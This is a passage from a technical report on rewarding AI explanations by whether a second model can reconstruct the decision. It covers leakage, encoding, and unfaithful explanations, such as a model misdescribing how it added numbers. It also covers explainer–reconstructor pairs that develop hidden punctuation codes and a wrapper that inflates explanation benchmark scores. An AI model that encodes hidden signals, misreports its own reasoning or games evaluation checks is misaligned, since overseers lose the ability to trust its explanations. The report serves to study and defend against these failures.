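# Rewarding explanations by whether a second model can reconstruct the decision from them

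## What it means to reward an explanation by reconstruction

A reconstruction reward trains a model to explain decisions. A second model reads the explanation and tries to recover the decision from it, and the first model receives more reward when the second does better. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that studies why models produce the outputs they do. In the late 2010s, researchers applied it to models that pick out the important words or pixels of an input. By 2026, they were applying it to language models that write their explanations in sentences.

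Reconstruction is appealing partly because the alternatives are poor. Comparing an explanation directly with the computation behind a decision is hard, because that computation consists of a very large number of unlabeled arithmetic operations. Asking people to rate explanations is easier, but people tend to rate highly whatever sounds good. Reconstruction requires only a reader and a record of what the model decided, without access to the model's inner workings or human ratings.

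Suppose a model moderates a social network and writes a short explanation each time it removes or keeps a post. It removes a post whose author promises to hurt a named neighbour, and writes "threatens a named person". A second model reads those four words and guesses whether the post stayed up. Here the removal is the *decision*, the four words are the *explanation* (many papers say *rationale*), the moderation model is the *explainer*, and the second model is the *reconstructor*. Different papers call the reconstructor a simulator, student, judge, predictor or layperson.

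### The reward and how training uses it

Write *y* for the decision, *e* for the explanation, and p(y | e) for the probability that the reconstructor assigns to the actual decision after reading the explanation. The basic reward is

log p(y | e).

With natural logarithms, the reward is 0 when the reconstructor gives the actual decision a probability of 1, −0.69 when it gives 0.5, and −4.61 when it gives 0.01. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) uses the negative of this quantity as a loss. Its explainer selects words from a text, and a deliberately simple classifier tries to recover another classifier's prediction from those words alone. The target is that prediction, whether or not it was correct, which is right for an explanation because wrong decisions also have reasons behind them.

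In the other common form the reconstructor also sees the input *x*, in our case the post:

log p(y | x, e).

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) built a reward on this form for explanations written in sentences. A reconstructor that can read the post will often guess the decision without the explanation. If it gives removal a probability of 0.85 from the post alone and 0.99 with the explanation, the explanation adds only log 0.99 − log 0.85, or about 0.15, to the log-probability. Rewarding the explainer for that difference instead of the full log-probability would not change the ranking of explanations for a given post, because the subtracted term does not depend on the explanation.

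Training then proceeds by reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, a scoring rule rates each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely, without needing a reference answer. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model writes eight explanations of the same text. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward from each explanation's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. An explanation is therefore reinforced when it scores above the group's average, even by a tiny margin.

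Most such systems also include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities over texts have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model before training. The training objective subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a constant β, from the reward. This is meant to keep the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

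### Sufficient, faithful, plausible

One view is that an explanation should let its reader predict the model's output. *Simulatability* is how much an explanation improves that prediction, and researchers usually trace the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In their "forward simulation" test, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They also proposed a counterfactual test, in which the person says what would have to change for the output to change. Later work mostly uses the version in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), in which the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how much the explanation improves the prediction for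 the altered input.

*Sufficiency* is a narrower property. An explanation is sufficient if a reader can recover the decision from it alone. The basic reward roughly measures sufficiency for one particular reconstructor.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what produced the decision, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

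Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more recent definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a paper about the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. They require the stated steps to make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion to actually depend on those steps, the text to disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning to be sound. The last requirement fits a little awkwardly with the others because, as they concede, a model can reason badly, and a faithful account would then report the bad reasoning.

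The same paper describes a finding by other researchers that shows how an explanation can be sufficient but unfaithful. When Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its internal activity included something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Anyone who follows that description will get 95 every time, but it omits a large part of the mechanism the model used.

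Conversely, an accurate explanation may not be enough to reconstruct the decision. Suppose the moderation model removes a post because the author has already posted the same thing nine times that day, and it gives the explanation "tenth identical post today". That is the actual reason for the removal, but a reconstructor that doesn't know the network's limit on repeat posts could guess that the post was removed or that it was left up.

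Good explanations often fall short in this way because people write them to be read alongside the question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, cite a quiz item about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The human-written explanation, that this "usually" indicates a good time, is of limited use to a reader who has only the answer choices. On one set of commonsense questions, a model reading only the human explanations chose the correct answer 68.6% of the time, while a model that also read the question reached 80.8%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the gap was only about one point (97.7% against 98.7%), probably because its instructions asked for self-contained explanations. These were people's explanations of correct answers, so the figures are evidence about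 sufficiency but not about faithfulness to a model.

An explanation can also be sufficient without offering any reasons. The simplest way is *leakage*, where the explanation gives the decision away, so the reader can recover it without weighing any reasons. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) calls the purest cases vacuous. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Two existing measures of explanation quality, both based on how well a model predicts the answer, gave such sentences high scores. *RORA* (2024) makes the same criticism of measures of this family.

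Leakage is normal in human explanations too. Hase and colleagues estimate that people's explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, and they do not consider this a fault in itself. They count an explanation as leaking if a model can recover the answer from the explanation alone. An explanation that gives excellent, self-contained grounds for the answer would also count, so the percentages are better read as how often explanations are sufficient to recover the answer than as how often they state it outright.

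*Encoding* is harder to spot. The explanation signals the decision through features that are not grounds for it, such as which irrelevant word it contains. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation that displays parts of the input as encoding if it predicts the label better than the displayed values alone could. Jacovi and Goldberg had already imagined such a system, which highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model.

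### Four explanations of one removal

Suppose the explainer tries four explanations of the decision about the post that threatens the neighbour, and a reconstructor that cannot see the post responds as follows. The numbers are invented but plausible.

| Explanation | Probability given to "removed" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Removed" | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| "Thank you for your understanding" | 0.99 | −0.010 |
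| "Breaks the rules" | 0.97 | −0.030 |
| "Threatens a named person" | 0.90 | −0.105 |

Four kinds of explanation might let a second model reconstruct a decision to remove a post. The first leaks the decision. The second encodes it in a phrase that has nothing to do with the post, but that the first model habitually attaches to removals, and the reconstructor knows the habit. The third, "breaks the rules", does little more than restate the verdict. The fourth gives the real reason for the removal.

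Some posts that contain threats stay up because they quote a song or report a crime, so a careful reader should not be certain that a post was removed just because it contains a threat. The explainer could honestly resolve this doubt by adding that the author means the threat and is not quoting anyone. It could also just state the decision by adding the word "removed", which is shorter and works for every removed post.

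A difference of 0.095 is small compared with the total gain available. An explanation that gave the reconstructor no information might leave it at even odds, for a reward of −0.693, so the real ground already achieves about 85% of the possible gain. Early in training, then, the reward favours grounds over uninformative explanations. But GRPO rescales whatever differences remain. If these four explanations formed one group, the standardised scores would be +0.74 for "Removed" and for the thank-you phrase, +0.22 for "Breaks the rules", and −1.69 for the real ground. The training step would most strongly discourage the only explanation that mentions the threat.

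A strong enough KL penalty can counteract this. At the optimum of the penalised objective, each explanation's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). The odds of "Removed" against the real ground therefore grow by a factor of (0.99/0.90)^(1/β), which is 2.6 when β = 0.1 and about 13,800 when β = 0.01. If the reference model was a thousand times more likely to name the threat than to write "Removed", the real ground remains more likely at β = 0.1, but "Removed" becomes more likely at β = 0.01. At either setting, the penalty favours whatever the reference model was already likely to write, whether that is a real ground or a signal.

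### Why one bit is enough

The ranking in the table depends on the chosen numbers, but there is a general argument behind it. Let Y be the decision and E the explanation, both varying from post to post. Let p* be the true frequency of each decision given each explanation, as opposed to the reconstructor's estimate p. Then, on average over posts,

E[log p(Y | E)] ≤ E[log p*(Y | E)] = −H(Y | E) ≤ 0.

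The E outside the brackets stands for the average. H(Y | E) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the decision that remains after reading the explanation. The first inequality holds because its two sides differ by a KL divergence between the true frequencies and the reconstructor's estimates, which is never negative. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses this step to train a network that selects informative parts of an input. *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) credits an earlier form of the bound to Barber and Agakov.

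The second inequality means that the average reward can reach its maximum of zero only when the remaining uncertainty is zero, which happens whenever each explanation occurs with one decision and never with the other. This condition doesn't depend on how the explanation reveals the decision. A full and truthful statement of grounds can meet it, but so can ending every removal notice with an exclamation mark and every other notice with a full stop.

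A yes/no decision carries at most one bit of information, and often less. If the network removes one post in ten, the decision carries 0.47 bits on average. A thirty-word explanation can hold far more, such as who made the threat, against whom, which rule it broke, and how close the call was. Once the reconstructor can reliably read the decision from the explanation, these other details don't increase the reward. The explainer may keep them because the KL penalty or its existing tendencies favour them, but it may also drop them or get them wrong without lowering the reward.

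The argument shows only that all explanations that determine the decision earn the same reward, not that training will find the bad ones. It also concerns the best possible reader, and an actual reconstructor may miss some signals. The *REV* paper therefore uses a notion of usable information, in which what a text conveys depends on the family of models that reads it. A reconstructor that had never seen the thank-you phrase in a removal notice would learn little from it, but almost any reader could infer the decision from the word "removed".

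### What the reconstructor sees, what it recovers and whether it learns

Systems that use reconstruction differ most in what the reconstructor sees. If it sees only the explanation, it cannot solve the task independently, so the explanation has to be self-contained. This penalizes explanations like the one about the hamburger, which are good but incomplete without the question. Showing the reconstructor the input as well fixes this, but a strong reconstructor may then work out the decision from the input and reward the explainer for text it hardly used. Leaking the decision can also still earn reward, because "Removed" helps a reader who has seen the post and is unsure. Hase and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the explanation alone reveals the decision.

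The target of the reconstruction varies more widely. In the moderation example, it is the model's own decision on the case at hand. Shu and colleagues used the correct answer instead. Their task is to tell human writing from AI writing, and their reconstructor is a small network trained on 21,263 judgments by volunteers to predict how people will judge a text after reading an explanation. To keep verdicts out of the explanations, they had the models write hints of the form "Look for…". People reached an estimated accuracy of 63.7% in the final experiment, compared with 51.3%, close to chance, with untrained explanations in the earlier data collection. This gain is real, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, because a hint can help a person spot AI writing whether or not the model relied on the same feature.

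A third possible target is the model's decisions on other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives reconstructors the model's original decision and has them predict what it will do when some details change, so an explanation that only restates the decision doesn't help. The idea is that a faithful explanation should reveal the model's criteria, which carry over to similar cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the stronger view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation-mark example is a reason for caution about that view, at least when the reconstructor only has to predict the case at hand.

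Finally, the target can be an internal state of the model, a long list of numbers computed on the way to an output. Treviso and Martins use a modest version of this, adding a term to their training objective that rewards the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal representation. In a more ambitious version, the reconstructor has to rebuild such a list from a written description. One bit can't carry enough information for that, but a larger target does not by itself prevent the explainer from encoding the numbers in the description.

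Whether a code can arise depends heavily on whether the reconstructor is frozen or trains with the explainer. Two models that learn together can settle on conventions that nobody else shares. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), one network passed its partner a single pixel of a handwritten digit, and the partner identified the digit with 96% accuracy. Treviso and Martins worried about such "trivial" protocols, and kept their reconstructor simple partly because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations.

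Shu and colleagues freeze their reconstructor during reinforcement learning, which gives some protection because a frozen reconstructor cannot learn a new convention. But it still responds to every association it learned before it was frozen, including mistaken ones, and the explainer has many thousands of attempts to find them. They also put a floor on the reward to limit the influence of the reconstructor's most extreme predictions. The floor does not limit high rewards, so an explanation that exploits a quirk of the reconstructor scores as well as one that helps a person.

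## Explanations made of words selected from the input

Before language models could write usable explanations, researchers mostly had text classifiers highlight words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that most later work of this kind starts from. The explainer reads the whole text and selects some of its words, and the reconstructor predicts the label from those words alone. The two networks train together, without examples of good explanations. Papers in this area call the explainer a generator or selector, the reconstructor an encoder or predictor, and the whole arrangement selective or cooperative rationalization.

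In this design, the reconstructor's prediction is the system's decision, so there is no separate classifier to explain. Training compares that prediction with the correct label. The reconstructor cannot use a word it never saw, a guarantee that later papers call certification of exclusion. The guarantee does not extend to the explainer, which reads the whole input. A word the explainer leaves out can still affect the decision by affecting which other words it picks.

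In Treviso and Martins's version, the reconstructor, which they call a "layperson", recovers the decision of a separate classifier, so the method can explain an existing classifier. Both designs have the same communication problem and the same opportunity to cheat.

### Short, connected selections

Let z_t be 1 if the explainer selects the t-th word of text *x* and 0 if it does not. Let enc(z, x) be the reconstructor's prediction from the selected words, and *y* the correct value. Lei and colleagues minimized the average of

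‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The squared error, with its sign reversed, serves as the reconstruction reward. The λ₁ term penalizes every selected word, and the λ₂ term penalizes every switch between selected and unselected words, which encourages the explainer to select phrases rather than scattered fragments. In the main experiment λ₂ was twice λ₁, so the penalty for five neighbouring words in the middle of a text was 5λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 9λ₁, while the penalty for five isolated words was 5λ₁ + 10λ₂ = 25λ₁. Because selecting a word is a yes/no choice, Lei and colleagues trained the explainer by reinforcement learning on sampled selections.

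Lei and colleagues tested their method on a collection of about 1.5 million beer reviews, whose writers had rated appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could predict the smell rating from praise for the taste. To reduce this problem, they built a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each of three aspects, choosing reviews whose ratings diverged. They evaluated the method on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence discusses.

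When the explainer selected words for appearance, 96.3% of them came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A comparison network that assigns an importance weight to each word reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% when it highlighted a similar share of the text.

These are impressive results for a system that never saw an annotated explanation, but they show only that the selected words were on the right topic. If a reviewer praises a beer's thick head and mentions in passing that the beer is brown, "brown" counts as a correct selection, whether or not the colour affected the rating.

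### A code made of punctuation marks

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, pointed out that the explainer and the reconstructor can do well on this objective without selecting any grounds. The explainer works out the label and then signals it to the reconstructor, for example by selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. The paper calls this failure degeneration. The example below shows it on two invented reviews, with the penalties from the formula above and λ₂ = 2λ₁.

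| Review | Rating | Grounds (penalty) | Code (penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pours slowly, with a thick white head. | Positive | "thick white head" (7λ₁) | full stop (3λ₁) |
| Pours slowly, with a murky grey body. | Negative | "murky grey" (6λ₁) | comma (5λ₁) |

Both reviews contain one comma and one full stop, so the punctuation carries no information about the beer. But once the explainer follows the convention, a reconstructor that has learned it makes no errors. The code is also shorter than the grounds, so the penalties meant to make explanations readable favour it, and its total loss is lower. A code based on position would work just as well, with the explainer selecting the last word of every positive review and the first word of every negative one.

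Something like this seems to happen in practice. Yu and colleagues trained the original design on the appearance sections of beer reviews and heavily penalized selections of more than 20% of the words or more than three pieces. One positive review praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the system selected only the words giving the beer's colour. Most such reviews open with the colour, so the explainer could use some colour words to signal one label and the rest to signal the other. Accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier that read everything. Yu and colleagues inferred that there was a code from the selected words and the poor accuracy, but they did not decode it, so the evidence is only suggestive. The earlier evaluation would have missed such a code, because colour words come from sentences about appearance and would have counted as correct.

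*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) traces the emergence of such a convention, between two networks that start without one, to the act of selection. Suppose half the reviews are positive and every review contains a full stop. Early in training, the explainer happens to select the full stop in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. Then 55% of the full stops that reach the reconstructor come from positive reviews, so it begins to treat a full stop as weak evidence that a review is positive. That makes the full stop a slightly better choice for positive reviews, so the explainer selects it more often in them and the imbalance grows.

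In Liu and colleagues' notation, a pattern *Z* can be independent of the label *Y* in the data, so that P(Y | Z) = P(Y), and still predict the label among the selections of a particular explainer *g*, so that P(Y | Z, g) ≠ P(Y). Earlier work had mostly looked for misleading correlations in the dataset, but this kind can arise even when the dataset has none. Liu and colleagues used a version of the beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had already removed such correlations, and they still found a system whose entire explanation for a positive appearance rating was one full stop. They admit they picked this example for effect.

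Liu and colleagues' broader evidence is harder to interpret. They trained an explainer only to select about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a reconstructor on the selected fragments. On reviews of beer aroma, the reconstructor reached about 95% accuracy on the training set, while a classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment. But a classifier trained on full reviews may do badly on fragments even when they are informative. The reconstructor's accuracy also did not carry over to new reviews, so it may have memorized much of the training set. The experiment is good evidence that a reconstructor will use whatever separates the training labels, but weaker evidence that the two networks had developed a shared code.

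### Adversaries against the code

Yu and colleagues proposed two changes to the design. In one, a classifier reads the full text and predicts the label, and the explainer receives that prediction along with the text. This helps because an explainer that has not worked out the label may select misleading words. It also makes cheating easier, since the explainer already has a predicted label that it can signal through its choice of words.

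The other change is meant to stop the cheating. An adversary, which they call the complement predictor, reads only the words that the explainer left out and tries to predict the label from them. If L_p is the reconstructor's loss and L_c the adversary's, the explainer pays an extra cost of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0),

so it avoids the cost only when the adversary's loss exceeds the reconstructor's by at least the margin *h*. In the punctuation example, the explainer leaves "thick white head" among the unselected words, where the adversary finds it. The code now costs more than the grounds.

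The table gives the results for ratings of appearance when the systems selected 10% of the words. Precision is the share of selected words that agree with the human annotations. A classifier given the full reviews was 87.59% accurate.

| System | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 82.05% | 86.14% |
| With adversary | 83.45% | 86.54% |
| With predicted label | 87.10% | 68.37% |
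| With both | 86.16% | 85.67% |

Giving the explainer the predicted label without adding the adversary brought accuracy almost level with the full-text classifier but cut precision by nearly 18 points. This system scored best of the four on the measure that training rewards, yet its explanations were the worst. Adding the adversary restored nearly all of the lost precision and lowered accuracy by about one point.

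The adversary did not force the explainer to select all the evidence. On a harder dataset, which contained only the sentences about appearance, a separate classifier could predict the rating from the unselected words 85.8% of the time when the explainer had the predicted label but no adversary. With the adversary, it was right 73.6% of the time, still far above chance. Two people who read only the unselected words were somewhat worse at guessing the rating under the full system than under the original design (58.0% against 63.5%), and they said more often that they had too little to go on. When a text contains more evidence than the length limit allows the explainer to select, some will always remain unselected. The adversary also doesn't prevent signalling, because an explainer that selects all the important words can still add a comma as a signal.

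Liu and colleagues instead use their adversary to exploit what the reconstructor has learned. The adversary selects words from a review that make the reconstructor predict the wrong label. This is easy if the reconstructor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, because the adversary can select the full stop in a negative one. It is harder if the reconstructor relies on real praise, which a negative review is unlikely to contain. Training then teaches the reconstructor to give even odds on whatever the adversary selects, so the explainer gains nothing by using the same trick.

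The attacker might select sincere praise from a review that is negative overall, which could teach the reconstructor to ignore praise. Liu and colleagues show that the reconstructor should still give a positive phrase a probability of at least 0.75 if such phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

The attacker succeeded very often against reconstructors of the original design, but only around 50% of the time after this extra training. The overlap between selected words and human annotations improved in all nine beer settings. The largest gain in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was from 48.8 to 57.8, and the smallest was from 58.8 to 59.7. Every text experiment used the same random seed, so the smallest gains are weak evidence of improvement. Overlap with human annotations also measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Liu and colleagues chose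 it because a system that selects trivial patterns can still predict accurately. Another 2025 method that they cite replaces the prediction loss with the size of the network's final internal representation.

### Reconstructors trained on random selections

Both kinds of adversary let the reconstructor learn from the explainer's choices and then try to limit the resulting harm. Jethani and colleagues prevent the reconstructor from learning from those choices at all. They first proved that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution for joint training under a length penalty selects at most one feature. The explainer can reserve a position for each class and signal the class by selecting that position. In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the choice of a single pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, while identifying one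 of ten digits takes only 3.3.

The alternative is to train the reconstructor on random selections. For each training example, a separate coin flip decides whether each feature stays visible. The flips don't depend on the input, so which features are visible carries no information about the label, and the reconstructor can learn only from the values of those features. In the beer example, the full stop is visible in about half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so the reconstructor learns that a full stop is not evidence for either label. The explainer trains against this reconstructor, but the reconstructor never trains on the explainer's selections. If the explainer starts to mark positive reviews with full stops, it earns log 0.5 each time, the same reward as for selecting nothing. Selecting "thick white head" earns more, because reviews with that phrase are more often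 positive.

Jethani and colleagues call the resulting system REAL-X. They also use a reconstructor trained in this way, EVAL-X, to test explanations from other systems. The system that had identified digits from one pixel with 96.0% accuracy dropped to 11.4% under EVAL-X, barely better than guessing. REAL-X's selections scored 86.7%, but the comparison favours REAL-X because it trains against the same kind of reconstructor as EVAL-X. In a more independent test, two radiologists ranked four systems by whether the regions they selected from chest X-rays would let the radiologists diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

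The coin flips leave about half of the features visible, so they almost never reduce a long text to just one or two words. This is a practical weakness because the length penalty encourages very short selections, and the reconstructor has to extrapolate when it reads them.

### When does a selection encode the decision?

Random training removes codes like the punctuation marks, but an explainer can still leave out inputs it used. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood protein that indicates heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death, and otherwise a chest X-ray may be. An explainer could show the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever showing the troponin result that determined the choice.

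Puli and colleagues wrote a definition that covers both this case and the punctuation code. Let e(x) be the set of features that the explainer selects from input *x*. For a particular set *v*, let x_v be the values of those features, and let E_v be 1 if the explainer selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some collection of explanations (v, a) that occurs with positive probability,

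y is not independent of E_v, given x_v = a.

An explanation is encoding if a reader who already knows the displayed values would learn more about the label from the fact that the explainer chose to display them. For example, knowing that a review ends with a full stop doesn't help a reader guess the rating, but knowing that the explainer selected the full stop reveals it. In a non-encoding explanation, the displayed values contain all the predictive information.

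With this definition, researchers can check the scores they use to compare explanations. Puli and colleagues use an example with three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*. When *c* is 1, the label copies *a* with probability 0.9, and when *c* is 0, it copies *b* with probability 0.9. An encoding explainer shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, and never shows *c*.

The scores ROAR and FRESH measure how well a model can predict the label from the features that the explainer did *not* select, and they rate the explanation higher when the prediction is poor. Both give the encoding explainer a perfect score, because the coin it leaves out along with *c* has no influence on the label. The complement adversary tests for much the same thing, so it can miss this kind of encoding too.

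EVAL-X does better. It scores an explainer by the average log-probability that a reader would give the label from the displayed values alone. An explainer that shows *c* together with the relevant coin scores −0.325, and the one that omits *c* scores −0.441. The best possible explanation therefore does not encode, a property Puli and colleagues call weak detection of encoding. But an explainer that always shows *a*, which also encodes nothing, scores only −0.611. If a length limit permits just one coin, the explainer that omits *c* scores highest.

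This affected REAL-X too. In Jethani and colleagues' experiments, REAL-X had reliably selected the feature that determined which others mattered. When Puli and colleagues allowed it to select only one part of the input, it left that feature out on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation and on every input in a task with pictures of cats and dogs.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X. The penalty is a constant times the average mutual information between E_v and the label, given the displayed values, and it is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. In the coin example, this mutual information is about 0.102. With the constant set to 20, as in their experiments, the explainer that hides *c* falls to about −2.5, while the one that always shows *a* stays at −0.611. With a large enough constant, an encoding explanation always scores below a non-encoding one, a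 property they call strong detection. In practice, other models have to estimate both parts of the score, and a large constant magnifies their errors.

Puli and colleagues also tried the score on a language model, Llama 3. They gave it short texts that described a day and a film with one adjective each, and some ended by telling the reader to swap the adjectives. The model had to judge the sentiment about the film and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases it listed the correct adjective but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film. It had not been trained to do this by a reconstruction reward, so selections can omit words that determined the decision even without any pressure to communicate efficiently.

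### Benchmark scores and how to inflate them

The most widely used scores for selected words come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark that collects datasets in which people have marked the passages supporting each answer. Let f(ŷ | x) be the probability that a model gives to its own decision ŷ after reading text *x*, and let *e* be the selected words. The two scores are

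comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x without e)

sufficiency = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | e).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should make the model less confident. Sufficiency in this form should be low, because the selected words should support the decision almost as well as the full text. This score tests the property that this report calls sufficiency, but the model acts as its own reconstructor. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that explanations marked by people do not necessarily do well on either score, so the scores can conflict with human explanations, which the field also uses as its standard of quality.

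A more serious problem is that both scores depend on how the model behaves on fragments of text, which it never has to process in normal use. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this with a wrapper around an existing model. A detector classifies the input as an ordinary text, a set of selected words or a text with the selected words removed. The wrapper passes ordinary texts to the original model. For selected words, it reports full confidence in the decision they were selected to explain, and for the remaining text it reports zero confidence in that decision.

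In one illustration, a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after the selected words are removed, so the explanation's comprehensiveness score is 0.3. The wrapper changes the 40% to zero, which raises the score to 0.7 without changing the decision or the explanation.

On a set of real film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on the model's attention weights. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores, and their sum is then at most 1. The wrapper raised this sum from 0.14 to 0.78, averaged over four ways of selecting words. One of the four, which selected words at random, scored 0.77 with the wrapper, while the best method without it scored 0.37.

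Hsia and colleagues also found ways around EVAL-X, which has its own reconstructor and so is immune to the wrapper. Their simplest method takes the model's decision and selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data, without using any information about how the model reached the decision. With one word, EVAL-X recovered the correct label 61.5% of the time, which exposes the method because it falls more than the allowed ten points below the model's own 92.5%. With ten words it reached 83.7%, which is within the margin, and with a hundred it reached 92.4%. Many of these words are evidence of the review's sentiment, since a review containing "dreadful" is probably negative, but they don't show what the model relied on, which may have been something else.

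Anyone with access to the EVAL-X reconstructor can make it produce a desired label from a single word, by trying the words of a review until one works. Keeping the reconstructor private helps only a little. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes on the same public data and selected words by majority vote among them. With selections of about 50 words or more, the original reconstructor also produced the desired label.

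## Written explanations and the penalty for giving the answer away

An explainer that writes sentences can simply state its decision, which an explainer limited to selecting words from the input can only signal indirectly. Hase and colleagues measured how often written explanations give the decision away, designed a score intended to account for this, and trained models to improve that score.

Earlier researchers mostly scored written explanations with BLEU, which counts the word sequences an explanation shares with one written by a person. If the correct answer is A but the model chose B, an explanation that argues for A will tend to score higher than one that argues for B, even though the model didn't choose A.

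Hase and colleagues used two datasets. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and its companion, CoS-E, supplies human explanations of the correct answers. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its companion, e-SNLI, also supplies human explanations. The explainers were copies of T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter language model, trained on these human examples both to answer and to explain.

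### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Let c(x, e) be 1 if the reconstructor predicts the decision correctly from the input *x* and the explanation *e*, and 0 if it does not. Let c(x) and c(e) be the same for predictions from the input alone and from the explanation alone. The gain from an explanation is

c(x, e) − c(x),

which is 1 if the explanation corrects a wrong guess, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise. An explanation leaks if c(e) = 1. *Leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) is the average gain among leaking explanations and the average gain among non-leaking ones, averaged with equal weight:

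LAS = ½ (mean gain if leaking + mean gain if not leaking).

Most explanations leak, so an ordinary average would mainly reflect the leaking ones. Suppose 8 of 10 explanations leak. Two of these correct a wrong guess and six change nothing, so their mean gain is 0.25. Of the other 2, one spoils a right guess and one changes nothing, so their mean gain is −0.5. The explanations look helpful by the ordinary mean, which is (2 − 1)/10 = 0.10, but harmful by LAS, which averages the two groups' means to get (0.25 − 0.5)/2 = −0.125.

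The example also shows a weakness of LAS. When nearly all the explanations leak, the few that don't still make up half the score. Here, one item out of ten determines the sign of the result. If the harmful explanation had changed nothing, LAS would have been +0.125.

The grouping is also rougher than the formula suggests. CommonsenseQA offered three options in the version they used, so a reconstructor that learns nothing from an explanation will still pick the right option about a third of the time, and in those cases the explanation will count as leaking. The non-leaking group consists of explanations from which the reconstructor guessed wrong. Some are neutral, but others point to the wrong answer, which tends to lower the group's average.

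The reconstructor was another T5-Base model, trained to predict the explainer's decisions. During training, Hase and colleagues sometimes hid the input and sometimes hid the explanation, so that one model could predict from the input, the explanation, or both. Without this step, the reconstructor relied too heavily on explanations and did badly when it had only the input, which would have exaggerated the gains from adding explanations.

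### Near-perfect reconstruction with little gain

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four model designs. In two designs, one model both answered and explained, and the designs differed in whether the model saw its own answer when it wrote the explanation. In the other two, one model wrote explanations first and a second model used them to choose the answer. One of these designs produced a single explanation per question, and the other produced one for each possible answer. The table gives the reconstructor's accuracy with both input and explanation, in percent, and LAS in percentage points.

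| Explanations | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90.11 | 14.73 | 98.36 | 4.31 |
| One model, answer visible | 92.31 | −1.31 | 99.97 | 4.34 |
| One model, answer hidden | 81.05 | −7.07 | 93.72 | −15.83 |
| Two models, one explanation | 82.21 | 3.76 | 93.87 | 0.55 |
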